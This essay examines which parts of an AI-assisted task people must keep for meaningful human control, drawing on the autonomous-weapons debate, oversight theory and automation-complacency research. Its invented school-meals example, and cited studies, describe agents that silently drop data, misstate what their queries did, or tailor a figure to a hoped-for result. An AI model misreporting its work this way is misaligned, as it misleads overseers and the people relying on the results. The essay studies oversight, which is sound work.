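# Which parts of a task people must keep to stay in control of AI-assisted work

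## Dividing a task between a person and an AI system

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans and carries out many steps with tools, and returns finished work. Researchers give agents data to analyse, programmers give them features to build, and office workers give them reports to draft. Increasingly, the person's part is to direct the work at the start and approve it at the end. This does not always give them control, since someone who approves a document that nobody has read has little more than formal authority over it. Meaningful human control, a term from the debate on autonomous weapons, means that people can actually shape and stop what a system does and can fairly be held responsible for it. For ordinary work, the practical question is which parts of a task a person must keep to have this kind of control.

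### Agents, delegation and oversight

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used products. It required each to work with little supervision, pursue a broad objective by breaking it into smaller ones, change its environment through tools, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. In practice, each product had to be able to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and have write access to a computer. A chatbot that recommends a way to merge two spreadsheets leaves the merging to the person, who will probably look at the result, whereas an agent merges them and goes on to the next step.

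The language model is only one component of an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes four: the model, the software around it (which supplies instructions, memory, tools and permissions), the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates the work. Two agents with the same model can therefore give their users quite different views of the work and different chances to interrupt it. Zhu and Cai also warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

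A person who delegates a task to an agent hands over the authority to carry it out and, as Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents*, considerable discretion over how to do it. They regard this as unavoidable, because people delegate in short, underspecified requests such as "fix a piece of code", and the agent has to fill in the rest. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) add in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation assigns responsibility as well as authority, and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. Splitting the task into pieces does not answer that question.

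Oversight, the counterpart of delegation, means watching a system's work, judging it, and stepping in when needed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes it similarly, as the ability to monitor agents in real time and override their actions where necessary. But agents can take far more steps than a person can follow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and recommends that they make decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Somebody has to choose those points, which is easier if they know what a task consists of.

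### The six parts of a task

In an invented example, an official in a city's education department wants to know whether free school meals raised attendance. The official gives an AI agent the pupil records and asks for a written report. The job combines research, software and writing, and it has six parts, each of which is one kind of decision or activity.

| Part | What it involves | In the school-meals job |
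|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Choosing the question and what would count as an answer | Asking whether free meals raised attendance, and for which pupils |
| Structuring | Fixing what the pieces are and how they fit together | Choosing the groups to compare, the measure of attendance and the outline of the report |
| Executing | Producing the pieces | Merging the records, writing the code, calculating the averages, drafting the text |
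| Checking | Finding out whether the pieces are right | Choosing tests, running them, comparing results with the original records |
| Integrating | Assembling the pieces into the finished work | Bringing figures, tables and text together so that they agree |
| Releasing | Letting the work take effect | Approving the report and sending it to the city council |

The parts do not always come in this order. A check may lead back to structuring the work, and a first result may change the question. Integrating and releasing are also easy to confuse, since both come at the end. Approving a release is a yes-or-no decision on work prepared by another person or a system, whereas integrating a report requires handling its pieces. Releasing should be treated separately because it is often hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of an email, which becomes irreversible once it is sent.

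Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses a coarser division, between planning and execution. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, using a classifier to sort the decisions in each session. Planning decisions covered the aim, the approach and the standard for calling the work finished. Execution decisions covered details such as the code, the files it touched and the commands the agent ran. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The figures cover interactive sessions with one product and depend on a model's classification of the transcripts, but they give a fair idea of how people divide this kind of work.

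The two categories "planning" and "execution" are too few for questions of control. "Planning" in Anthropic's sense includes the goal, much of the structure and the standard for checking, and a person could keep one of these while giving up the others. Choosing which pupils stay in a table would probably count as "execution" because it is done in a line of code, but it can change what the final number measures.

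### Three reasons for keeping a part

A person may keep part of a task because they do it better than the agent, because they enjoy it or it makes the job feel like their own, or because giving it away would mean losing control of the whole task. Only the third reason bears on meaningful human control. An official who writes livelier introductions than the agent, or simply likes writing them, may have a good reason to continue, but could give them up and still be in charge of the report. Better models weaken the first reason, but an official who must answer to the council for a report needs some control over it even if the agent is the better analyst.

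*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) found that the more pointless a task felt to workers, the more they wanted AI to take it over. In the survey, 202 US workers rated tasks from their own occupations, 171 tasks in all. The questions were based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs" and covered whether the task felt pointless, whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing it, and whether it served only bureaucracy or appearances. An increase of one standard deviation in the pointlessness score was associated with an increase of 0.39 points, on a five-point scale, in the wish to automate. The workers also thought that such tasks needed less of their own involvement, by about 0.22 points.

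These answers are good evidence of what workers value, but much weaker evidence about control. One nurse in the survey rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful, and recording patients' medical information and vital signs as less meaningful. Yet hospitals use those records to find out what happened when a treatment goes wrong. Ghia and colleagues acknowledge that tasks which feel pointless may serve compliance or accountability, and argue that automation could preserve those functions if AI performs the tasks reliably. That seems right for the record itself, but it leaves open whether people who no longer keep the record could tell when it is wrong. The survey did not cover this. It measured how much collaboration workers thought they would need to contribute for the task to succeed.

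People also do not reliably value the parts that AI is bad at. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, used the same workers and tasks, and extended the ratings to 10,131 tasks with a language model. It classed a task as "exposed" if AI could plausibly perform it or speed it up substantially, as estimated from patents. Tasks that workers associate with happiness and with freedom in how to do them were more likely to be exposed. Tasks that depend on relationships and meeting in person were less exposed. Exposed tasks also scored higher on creativity, but that difference did not appear when the team repeated the analysis with human ratings alone. These results do not establish that AI does the exposed tasks better, but they do count against the assumption that people will keep the work they most enjoy because machines cannot do it.

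Surveys also show that people want control, usually alongside other motives. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), which covered 844 occupational tasks, workers who resisted automation cited the loss of the human touch, creative control and their own agency in decisions. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, measured some of these motives separately. They asked 289 US adults about 45 uses of AI agents, from booking travel to coping with distress. People tended to want more automation when they trusted the agent, and less when they worried about a less fulfilling life. How much human collaboration they thought a task required was not independently associated with how much of it they wanted to automate. Evidently, people can want an agent to do most of a job and still want to be involved.

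Wheeler and colleagues emphasise one form of involvement, final approval. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Explicit requests of this kind were fairly rare, with 8.8% of the usable written answers asking to keep review, approval, override or the final decision. For an appointment, approval is probably enough, since the person can see at a glance whether the time is convenient. A research report is harder to judge at a glance, and the fact that people want to approve it does not show whether approval would give them control.

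### The school-meals report

The official's records cover 2,000 pupils, 1,000 in the free-meals programme and 1,000 outside it. In the programme, 900 pupils stayed at their schools all year and had an average attendance of 92%, while 100 left their schools during the year and had an average of 60%. Outside the programme, 980 stayed, with an average of 90%, and 20 left, with an average of 60%. The official wants to know about all the pupils who started the year but, like most people who write a short request, does not say so.

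The agent has a list of pupils from September and another from July. It merges them and keeps only the pupils who appear on both, which removes the 120 leavers. The code runs without an error, and the agent calculates the two averages. The report states that free school meals raised attendance by 2.0 percentage points but does not mention the leavers.

With every pupil counted once, the averages are:

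- In the programme: (900 × 92 + 100 × 60) ÷ 1,000 = 88,800 ÷ 1,000 = 88.8%
- Outside the programme: (980 × 90 + 20 × 60) ÷ 1,000 = 89,400 ÷ 1,000 = 89.4%

| | Leavers dropped | Everyone counted |
|---|---|---|
| In the programme | 92.0% | 88.8% |
| Outside the programme | 90.0% | 89.4% |
| Difference | +2.0 points | −0.6 points |

Counting the pupils who left turns the gain into a small loss. Leavers attended equally badly in both groups, but the programme had five times as many of them, so dropping them raises its average by 3.2 points and the other group's by only 0.6. If only 20 pupils had left the programme, with the same attendance figures, the true difference would have been 1.96 points and the agent's shortcut would have done almost no harm. Whether the same line of code reverses the conclusion depends on the dataset.

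The corrected figure does not prove that free meals reduced attendance. The two groups may have differed from the start, and families move for many reasons. The report can legitimately give an average for pupils who stayed all year if it labels it that way. Presenting that average as the result for all pupils is a silent defect, an error that triggers no warning and passes the checks provided.

Real agents make errors of this kind. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, examined a data-analysis agent called DS-STAR on 1,054 test tasks. It scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those failures it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any problem. The most common silent error was a wrong scope or selection, as with the leavers. In one case an agent lost a year of data in the same kind of merge. The written explanation that comes with a result may not reveal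 the error either. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes how an agent may say it left out trial accounts when its query had included them.

How often this happens depends heavily on the model. The agent that Yan and colleagues examined ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger model might well have done better. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) compared how well models prepared data from surveys that follow the same people over many years. The best model's data gave exactly the right coefficients in all six regressions the researchers re-ran. The worst model mishandled missing values in scripts that ran without warnings, and only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data exposed the errors. Better models will make the school-meals error rarer, but they may not make it easier to catch, because people tend to watch a system less closely when it has usually been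 right, which researchers call automation complacency.

Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 kinds of agent failure. The users tended to rate the more severe failures as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These ratings are impressions rather than tests of what people detect, but the school-meals report fits the pattern. The official who opens it finds two plausible averages, a modest gain and a text that agrees with both.

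A person could have taken charge of any of the six parts: wording the question, laying out the comparison, merging the lists, testing the result, assembling the report or signing it off. The official worded the question and signed off the report, but the council still received a figure with the wrong sign. Which part would a person have had to keep to discover the 120 missing pupils?

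## What makes human control meaningful

The official in the school-meals example could have refused to sign the report, and so had some control over it. Whether that was enough control depends on the standard. The most developed standard comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. For more than a decade, diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have argued over what a commander must know and be able to do for an attack by such a weapon to remain a human decision.

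### The phrase and the critical functions

Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" into the debate in 2013. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), its background paper for a UN meeting of experts, explains the phrase from two premises. The first is that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without clearly understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Some human control is therefore necessary, and it must be substantial. Article 36 used "meaningful" to name that threshold and deliberately left open where it lies.

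The person at the button has the authority to fire and causes the attack, but hardly knows what they are attacking. An official who approves a report after reading only its summary is in a similar position, although far less is at stake. Researchers have studied how readily people end up in this position, in both weapon release and civilian automation.

Article 36 lists four key elements of human control:

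- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that its users can understand how it works
- accurate information for the user about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the surroundings in which it will operate
- a human decision made while that information is still current, with a chance to step in later if necessary
- accountability, both for the commander and for the wider system that produces and maintains the technology

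Most of these elements concern the people and institutions around the weapon. Even the weapon's predictability depends partly on where and for how long it operates. In equally complex environments, a weapon that covers a larger area or runs for longer is harder to predict, and so harder to control. After launch, civilians may enter the area or the commander's intentions may change. The necessary information can come from many people and systems, but it must come together at some point so that someone can make an informed judgement.

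Concern about autonomy in weapons centres on their "critical functions", which are identifying and selecting targets and applying force to them, rather than on functions such as navigation or balance. The reason is largely legal. The laws of war apply to human beings, and they require those who plan or decide upon an attack to verify the target, choose the means and cancel the attack if circumstances change. A commander can leave navigation, but not target selection, to a machine without giving up any of these judgements. Article 36 argues that programming the legal rules into the weapon would not be enough, because the law calls for human judgement case by case. On this argument, a person would still have to judge whether an attack was lawful even if the weapon could tell tanks from buses better than any soldier.

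The same hardware can be under human control in one arrangement and not in another. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) gives the example of an armed drone, which is an ordinary weapon when a human operator directs it at a specific target but becomes part of an autonomous weapon when it takes its instructions from a separate computer and sensor system. The organisation therefore wants rules about the process by which people and machines reach a decision, because rules about particular objects would not distinguish the two cases.

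### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States had chosen different wording before Article 36 proposed its own. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept this phrase. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase had been a centrepiece of the American position in the UN talks and that changing it would have been very significant.

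The two formulas overlap, but the American one is more permissive. A commander can exercise judgement well before an attack, for example when deciding to send the weapon out, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still affect what happens afterwards. The American wording also covers the use of force in general, while Article 36 wants control over each individual attack. "Appropriate" allows the required level to vary with the weapon and the situation, and sets no minimum. Article 36 prefers "meaningful" because it is general and suggests more than an administrative or technical step, but concedes that any of these adjectives stays vague until states say what it requires. Human Rights Watch (2023) similarly argued that the 2023 revision of the American text missed an opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 version.

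The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In September 2026, a group of government experts finished a report meant to prepare for negotiations. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying an investigation by The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. They removed a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack, a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethical considerations, and references to explainability and traceability. The report still says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

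Much of the deleted material is close to the key elements from 2016. Governments kept the general statement that humans must be in control but dropped much of the detail that would have made it specific. A company could do the same by requiring a human to approve everything its AI agents produce, with no rule about what that person must know. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

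The deleted review requirement would have guaranteed little by itself, because a duty to review has to come with time to do it. IANS also relays that the US military used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. One person reviewing 1,000 targets around the clock would have about 86 seconds for each, though many people presumably shared the work.

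The treaty's members did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty at their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument. They postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

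Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a text on the screen at about two in the morning would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold regards the result as a failure, while the Swiss presidency called it a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Thirteen years after Article 36 introduced its phrase, no treaty yet defines the control it refers to.

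### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have said more than the diplomats about what such control consists of. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) based their account on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people have the control that responsibility requires if their actions come from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to whole systems of people, machines and institutions, and arrive at two conditions for meaningful human control.

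The tracking condition is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. The tracing condition is that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who designed or used the system. That person must have been able to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking concerns what a system would do if the reasons or the facts were different, so one good result cannot establish it. If there had been only 20 leavers in the school-meals programme, the report would have been almost right, but only by luck. The agent would still have failed the tracking condition, because it would have dropped the leavers however many there were and whatever the official wanted to know.

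Tracing means that a person can be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the time of a crash, but is responsible because they chose to drink and then drive. In the same way, a person who understood an automatic system when they switched it on in the evening can be responsible for what it does at night, even if nobody is at the controls. This matters for AI agents, which often work for hours while the person does something else.

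A system can meet one condition and fail the other. A soldier who lays a landmine knows how it works and that others may hold them responsible for its victims, so the tracing condition holds. But the mine fails the other condition because it doesn't respond to the facts that matter or to any reason its owner may have for wanting it to stop. It explodes whether a child or a soldier steps on it, even after the war has ended.

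The opposite case is easier to find in an office. Suppose the city's data department once wrote a note saying that attendance figures must cover every pupil who started the year, and the agent finds and follows it. The report now correctly shows a loss of 0.6 points. The agent would have counted differently if the note had defined the group differently, so on this point its work tracks the department's reasons. But the note's author retired years ago without having heard of AI agents, the official does not know how the agent decides which pupils to count, and the technician who installed it assumes that someone else is responsible for its output. No one could fairly answer for the figure, even though it is right.

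The technician understands the agent and the official understands the purpose of the report, but their combined knowledge does not meet the tracing condition, which requires at least one person who understands both the system's possible effects and their own responsibility. Article 36 has a similar requirement that information about the aim, the technology and the context be brought together somewhere.

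The tracking condition has its own problem, because people involved in the same work often want different things. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) asks whose reasons a system should track. Suppose the official privately hopes for a flattering result, and the agent drops the leavers because the wording of the request hints at that hope. The agent then responds very well to the person who instructed it but misleads the council. If a system instead had to respond to whatever is morally right, regardless of who wants it, a machine that always did the right thing and ignored everyone's instructions would meet the condition, though it would be odd to call this human control.

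For ordinary work, it is reasonable to start with why someone assigned the task. The council wants an evaluation so that it can decide about the meals programme, so the reasons that count are those that bear on this decision. The official's own preferences count as far as the job gives the official discretion. Hard cases remain, such as when the council itself wants a flattering figure. An agent that supplies one may be under the council's control, even though the council is using that control badly. The subject here is whether people have control, which is separate from whether they use it well.

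### What the overseer needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system, and a designer who stopped working on it long ago could satisfy the tracing condition. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum, Sebastian Biewer and colleagues (2024) focus on the person who oversees the system while it is in use. They start from the claim that oversight mainly serves to reduce risk, and name four conditions the overseer has to meet.

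| Condition | What it means | The official in the school-meals job |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what the system does or what effects it has | Met: the official can reject the report or order a new analysis |
| Access to knowledge | The overseer can find out what matters about the system and the situation | Doubtful: the records exist, but the report gives no sign that 120 pupils are missing |
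| Self-control | The overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through | Probably met, unless the deadline leaves no time to think |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer actually wants to do what the role is for | Met: the official wants a correct report |

Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A junior employee may see that an agent is about to delete the wrong files but lack permission to stop it. A reviewer at the end of a double shift may have the knowledge and power to intervene but be too tired to use them. A manager whose bonus depends on speed may not want to find errors. Organisations often respond to concerns about AI by giving someone a stop button, which provides only some causal power.

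Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for how the oversight goes. On this view, oversight is effective when the overseer is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If they are right, an organisation cannot make someone responsible just by putting their name on a form. It can dismiss the official for signing a misleading report, but the blame is unfair if the official could not reasonably have learned about the missing pupils. The law already requires human oversight for some civilian uses of AI, so it is important to know what an overseer must have.

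Whether the official had reasonable access to the knowledge is debatable. Anyone with the two lists could have counted the pupils, but the official would first have needed a reason to. Sterz and colleagues emphasise that such access depends on working conditions and the system's technical design as well as on the person. If the agent had printed "2,000 pupils in September, 1,880 in this analysis" at the top of the report, the official could have discovered this defect much more easily.

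### From weapons to ordinary work

These standards developed mostly around weapons and other high-risk systems. The case for applying them to research, software and writing takes the form of a short argument:

1. For people to control a weapon meaningfully, their control must attach to its critical functions.
2. The reasons for this, responsibility and responsiveness to human reasons, also hold outside war.
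3. Ordinary tasks have critical functions too.

If all of this is true, meaningful control of an ordinary task also has to attach to its critical functions.

Human control must attach to the critical functions of a weapon, because a person can do most of the work while controlling very little of what matters. For example, a pilot might steer a drone by hand all day while software picks the targets and fires. A person can control a critical function without carrying it out or approving each instance of it. Article 36 accepts anti-missile systems that detect and shoot at incoming rockets by themselves. Their users can understand what will trigger them, and can limit where and for how long they operate. Its proposed rules for other autonomous weapons similarly require users to understand the system, evaluate the context, and limit the duration and area of use.

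With this qualification, the claim is plausible and more useful for ordinary work. The official would not have had to merge the lists of pupils by hand. Telling the agent to keep every pupil on the September list, and having some way to know that it had done so, would have given the official control over that decision.

Some of these reasons do not hold outside war. Many opponents of autonomous weapons believe that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, and a misleading attendance figure does nothing comparable. The rules on attacks do not apply to city councils either. But responsibility and responsiveness are not specific to war. The council needs someone who can explain the figure and answer for it, and a report that addresses what the council is trying to find out.

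Institutions can deal with some harms without holding a person responsible. A software company might compensate anyone harmed by its product, whether or not a person was at fault, and insure itself against the cost. This is sensible for many harms, but it only settles who pays. The report would still count the wrong pupils, and the council would still have nobody to ask why. The reasons for keeping a person responsible also apply only where other people rely on the work or bear its effects. If someone asks an agent to sort their holiday photos and dislikes the result, nobody has to answer to anyone else for it.

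The least certain part of the argument is that ordinary tasks have critical functions. A weapon's critical functions are easy to name and are the same for every model, but a report or a program has no moment that corresponds to firing. As a workable definition, a decision is critical if a different choice could change what the finished work tells people or does to them, in a way that someone would have to answer for. In software, a rule about who may open a patient's file is critical, but the colour of a button usually is not. In a newspaper article, an accusation against a named person is critical, but the order of two background paragraphs rarely is. In the school-meals report, the choice of which pupils to count was critical because it determined whether the programme appeared to help.

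Ordinary tasks have critical functions, but people often cannot list them in advance. How much it mattered to drop the leavers depended on the records. The agent made that decision while executing the task, and someone thinking about goals and approvals would be unlikely to look there. A commander at least knows to watch the choice of target, but the official first has to find out which decisions deserve attention, and the argument includes no method for doing that.

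### Objections

#### Vagueness

The most common complaint about meaningful human control is that nobody knows what "meaningful" means. Article 36 answered that "appropriate" and "effective" are no clearer, and that the important task is to spell out the elements of such control. That answer was reasonable in 2016, but it is less satisfactory now that governments have shown, in 2026, that they can keep the general idea and delete the elements. The complaint is a good reason not to use the phrase without spelling out its elements.

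The objection is weaker against the conditions developed since. In a particular case, one can find out whether the agent would have kept the leavers if the official had wanted them counted, whether anyone involved understood how it chose the pupils, and whether the official had the time and records to notice that some were missing. People must still judge how much knowledge or power is enough, but courts routinely make the same kind of judgement when they apply the standard of "reasonable care".

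#### Lower and reversible stakes

No one can reverse a mistaken killing, but an author can correct a report and a programmer can restore the previous version of a program. Ordinary work therefore justifies less demanding control, with fewer and simpler checks, and an "undo" command may be enough for trivial tasks. Article 36 also treats control as a matter of degree.

But people can only reverse an error they have noticed. The school-meals report contains a silent defect, and the council may act on it for years. If the council extends the programme to more schools because of a gain that does not exist, it will have spent the money by the time someone corrects the figure. Ordinary work can also have grave consequences, since hospitals and power stations run on software and an error in it can kill people. How much control a task needs should therefore depend on what could go wrong and how soon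 anyone would notice, and people can't judge either of these just from knowing that the task is civilian.

#### Many small steps

Most of an AI agent's steps are too small to call decisions, and people cannot approve them all. There may be no point where a person could step in and exercise judgement, the way a commander can before an attack.

The weapons debate has a version of this problem. The organisation Article 36 points out that one "attack" may involve several uses of force against several objects, so the law does not require a new judgement for every shot, but it does require an attack to have some boundary in space, time or concept. The organisation worries that autonomous weapons will stretch this boundary until an entire operation counts as one "attack". A commander could then approve the operation because its expected overall results were acceptable, even though some actions within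 it were unlawful.

Approving a finished report as a whole carries the same danger. The official can find it sound overall even though it contains a step that no one in the department would have accepted if asked. The remedy is to choose units of work that are large enough to spare people from approving every command and small enough for them to judge. For the school-meals job, one unit might be everything that determines which pupils are in the table. The comparison with the laws of war is limited, because those laws recognise an attack as a unit of judgement, even if people argue about its edges, while data analysis has no comparable standard unit. The official or the agent has to decide where each unit begins and ends, and whoever does so influences what the official sees.

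#### Software as human control

One could also argue that control was never missing, because people wrote the software, chose its rules and decided to use it, so whatever it does carries out human decisions. This is often correct for conventional programs. Programmers who write payroll software know the tax rules it applies and can foresee nearly everything it will do with them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow designers to satisfy the tracing condition, as these programmers do. Article 36 likewise accepts that a weapon may carry out a programmed process, such as firing at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles, provided that a commander has anticipated what it will do when judging whether the attack is lawful.

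The argument fails when nobody could have anticipated the choice. Developers train the language model in an AI agent on vast amounts of text and examples, and do not write down how it should treat pupils who change schools. They may know that it sometimes drops records when it merges tables, but they cannot know that doing so with this data would turn a small loss into a gain, because they have never heard of the city or its meals programme. During the job, the agent itself wrote the code that removed the leavers, and nobody in the education department read it.

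## Why people who supervise automation miss its failures

Nobody in the education department read the agent's code or counted the pupils in its table, though someone could have. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in cockpits and industrial control rooms, and they put much of the blame on the job itself rather than on carelessness. Watching a system that usually works is difficult, and it prepares people badly for when the system fails.

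### Complacency, bias and situation awareness

Besides complacency, in which people watch a usually correct system less closely, researchers describe two related problems, automation bias and loss of situation awareness. Automation bias is a tendency to rely on automated recommendations or alarms for judgments people should make themselves. It leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because no warning came (an error of omission). People with situation awareness notice the relevant facts, understand them and anticipate what will happen next. A pilot on autopilot may lose awareness of the aircraft, such as its altitude, or of the automation, such as its mode.

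All of these could have affected the school-meals report. If the agent had already produced thirty accurate reports, complacency might have led the official to stop comparing them with the records. If a head teacher had mentioned that many families were leaving, and the official had trusted the agent's figure anyway, that would be automation bias. An official who does not know that the agent merged two lists lacks situation awareness.

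Complacency affects what people look at, automation bias affects what they accept, and situation awareness is what they know. A problem with one often leads to a problem with another, since someone who stops looking soon knows less, but each needs a different remedy. An official who carefully reads every page of the report is not complacent, yet may still know nothing about the merge, and rereading the report would not help.

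### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of why supervision is hard is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which considers industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator is responsible for anything abnormal. Designers automate such plants partly because they regard operators as unreliable and inefficient. But designers can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

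Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make the output swing above and below the target. An expert who has only been watching for a long time may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often. They acquire this knowledge only by acting and seeing the results.

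Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over has no time for this. People usually take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal when they probably have less.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

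A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so the operator can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the operator's judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to judge the results.

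The most successful automated systems may therefore need the most investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice. The first people to supervise automated plants had often run them by hand and could still use those skills, but Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have them. Researchers have since measured such losses of skill in several kinds of work.

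The paper is an argument based on other people's studies and does not measure how often any of this happens, but its practical advice is still useful. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Operators might also run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift.

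### A complacency experiment

Ten years later, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored its systems for malfunctions. They also had to notice malfunctions that the routine missed.

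The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability either stayed constant, at a low or a high level, or switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people working with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. High reliability alone does not explain this result, because the constant routine sometimes had low reliability. People seem to have watched less closely when the routine's behaviour never changed.

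When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The later review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. This qualifies Bainbridge's pessimism about monitoring, although the sessions ended at about the point where the vigilance studies would predict that monitoring starts to get worse.

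It also suggests that complacency has more to do with how people divide their attention than with laziness. Someone who has to steer, manage fuel and monitor a routine will neglect the task that seems to need the least attention. People who use AI agents often divide their attention in this way, because they delegate work partly to free themselves for something else. An official who set aside an afternoon for one report would be much more likely to find its errors than one who opened it between two meetings.

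### The four stages of automation

An alarm and an autopilot are both automation, but they leave people with very different jobs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four stages at which a machine can take over from a person. The table applies these stages to a hospital and to one decision in the school-meals job.

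| Stage | In a hospital | In the school-meals job |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Alerting staff to abnormal symptoms | Finding the September and July lists |
| Analysing it | Combining the symptoms into a diagnosis | Working out that 120 pupils appear only in September |
| Selecting an action | Recommending a treatment | Choosing whether to keep or drop those pupils |
| Carrying it out | Delivering the drug with an automatic pump | Running the merge |

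Automation can do more or less at each stage. When selecting an action, a low-level system offers several options, a higher-level system acts unless a person objects, and a system at the highest level acts alone. The level of automation at one stage is largely independent of the level at the others. For example, a doctor can choose the treatment after a fully automatic diagnosis, or make the diagnosis and let a computer choose the treatment.

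These stages describe how a single decision comes about, whereas each of the six parts of a task can contain many decisions. The school-meals agent went through all four stages while executing the work, and the official saw none of them.

### The 2014 meta-analysis

If automation helps when it works but leaves people unprepared when it fails, more automation might increase both the benefit and the harm. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect because higher trees fall harder, as Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, their 2020 reply to critics. Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

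The degree of automation is how much of a task is automated, counting how many stages the automation reaches and how much it does at each. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated, with fully manual work at zero. A condition ranked higher if its automation did more at the same stage, did the same amount at a later stage, or did more at a later stage. They could not rank a system that did a lot at an early stage against one that did a little at a later stage, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison.

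They also ranked the results. Two conditions tied for performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Ranking loses the size of the effects, but few of the original studies had reported effect sizes in a usable form.

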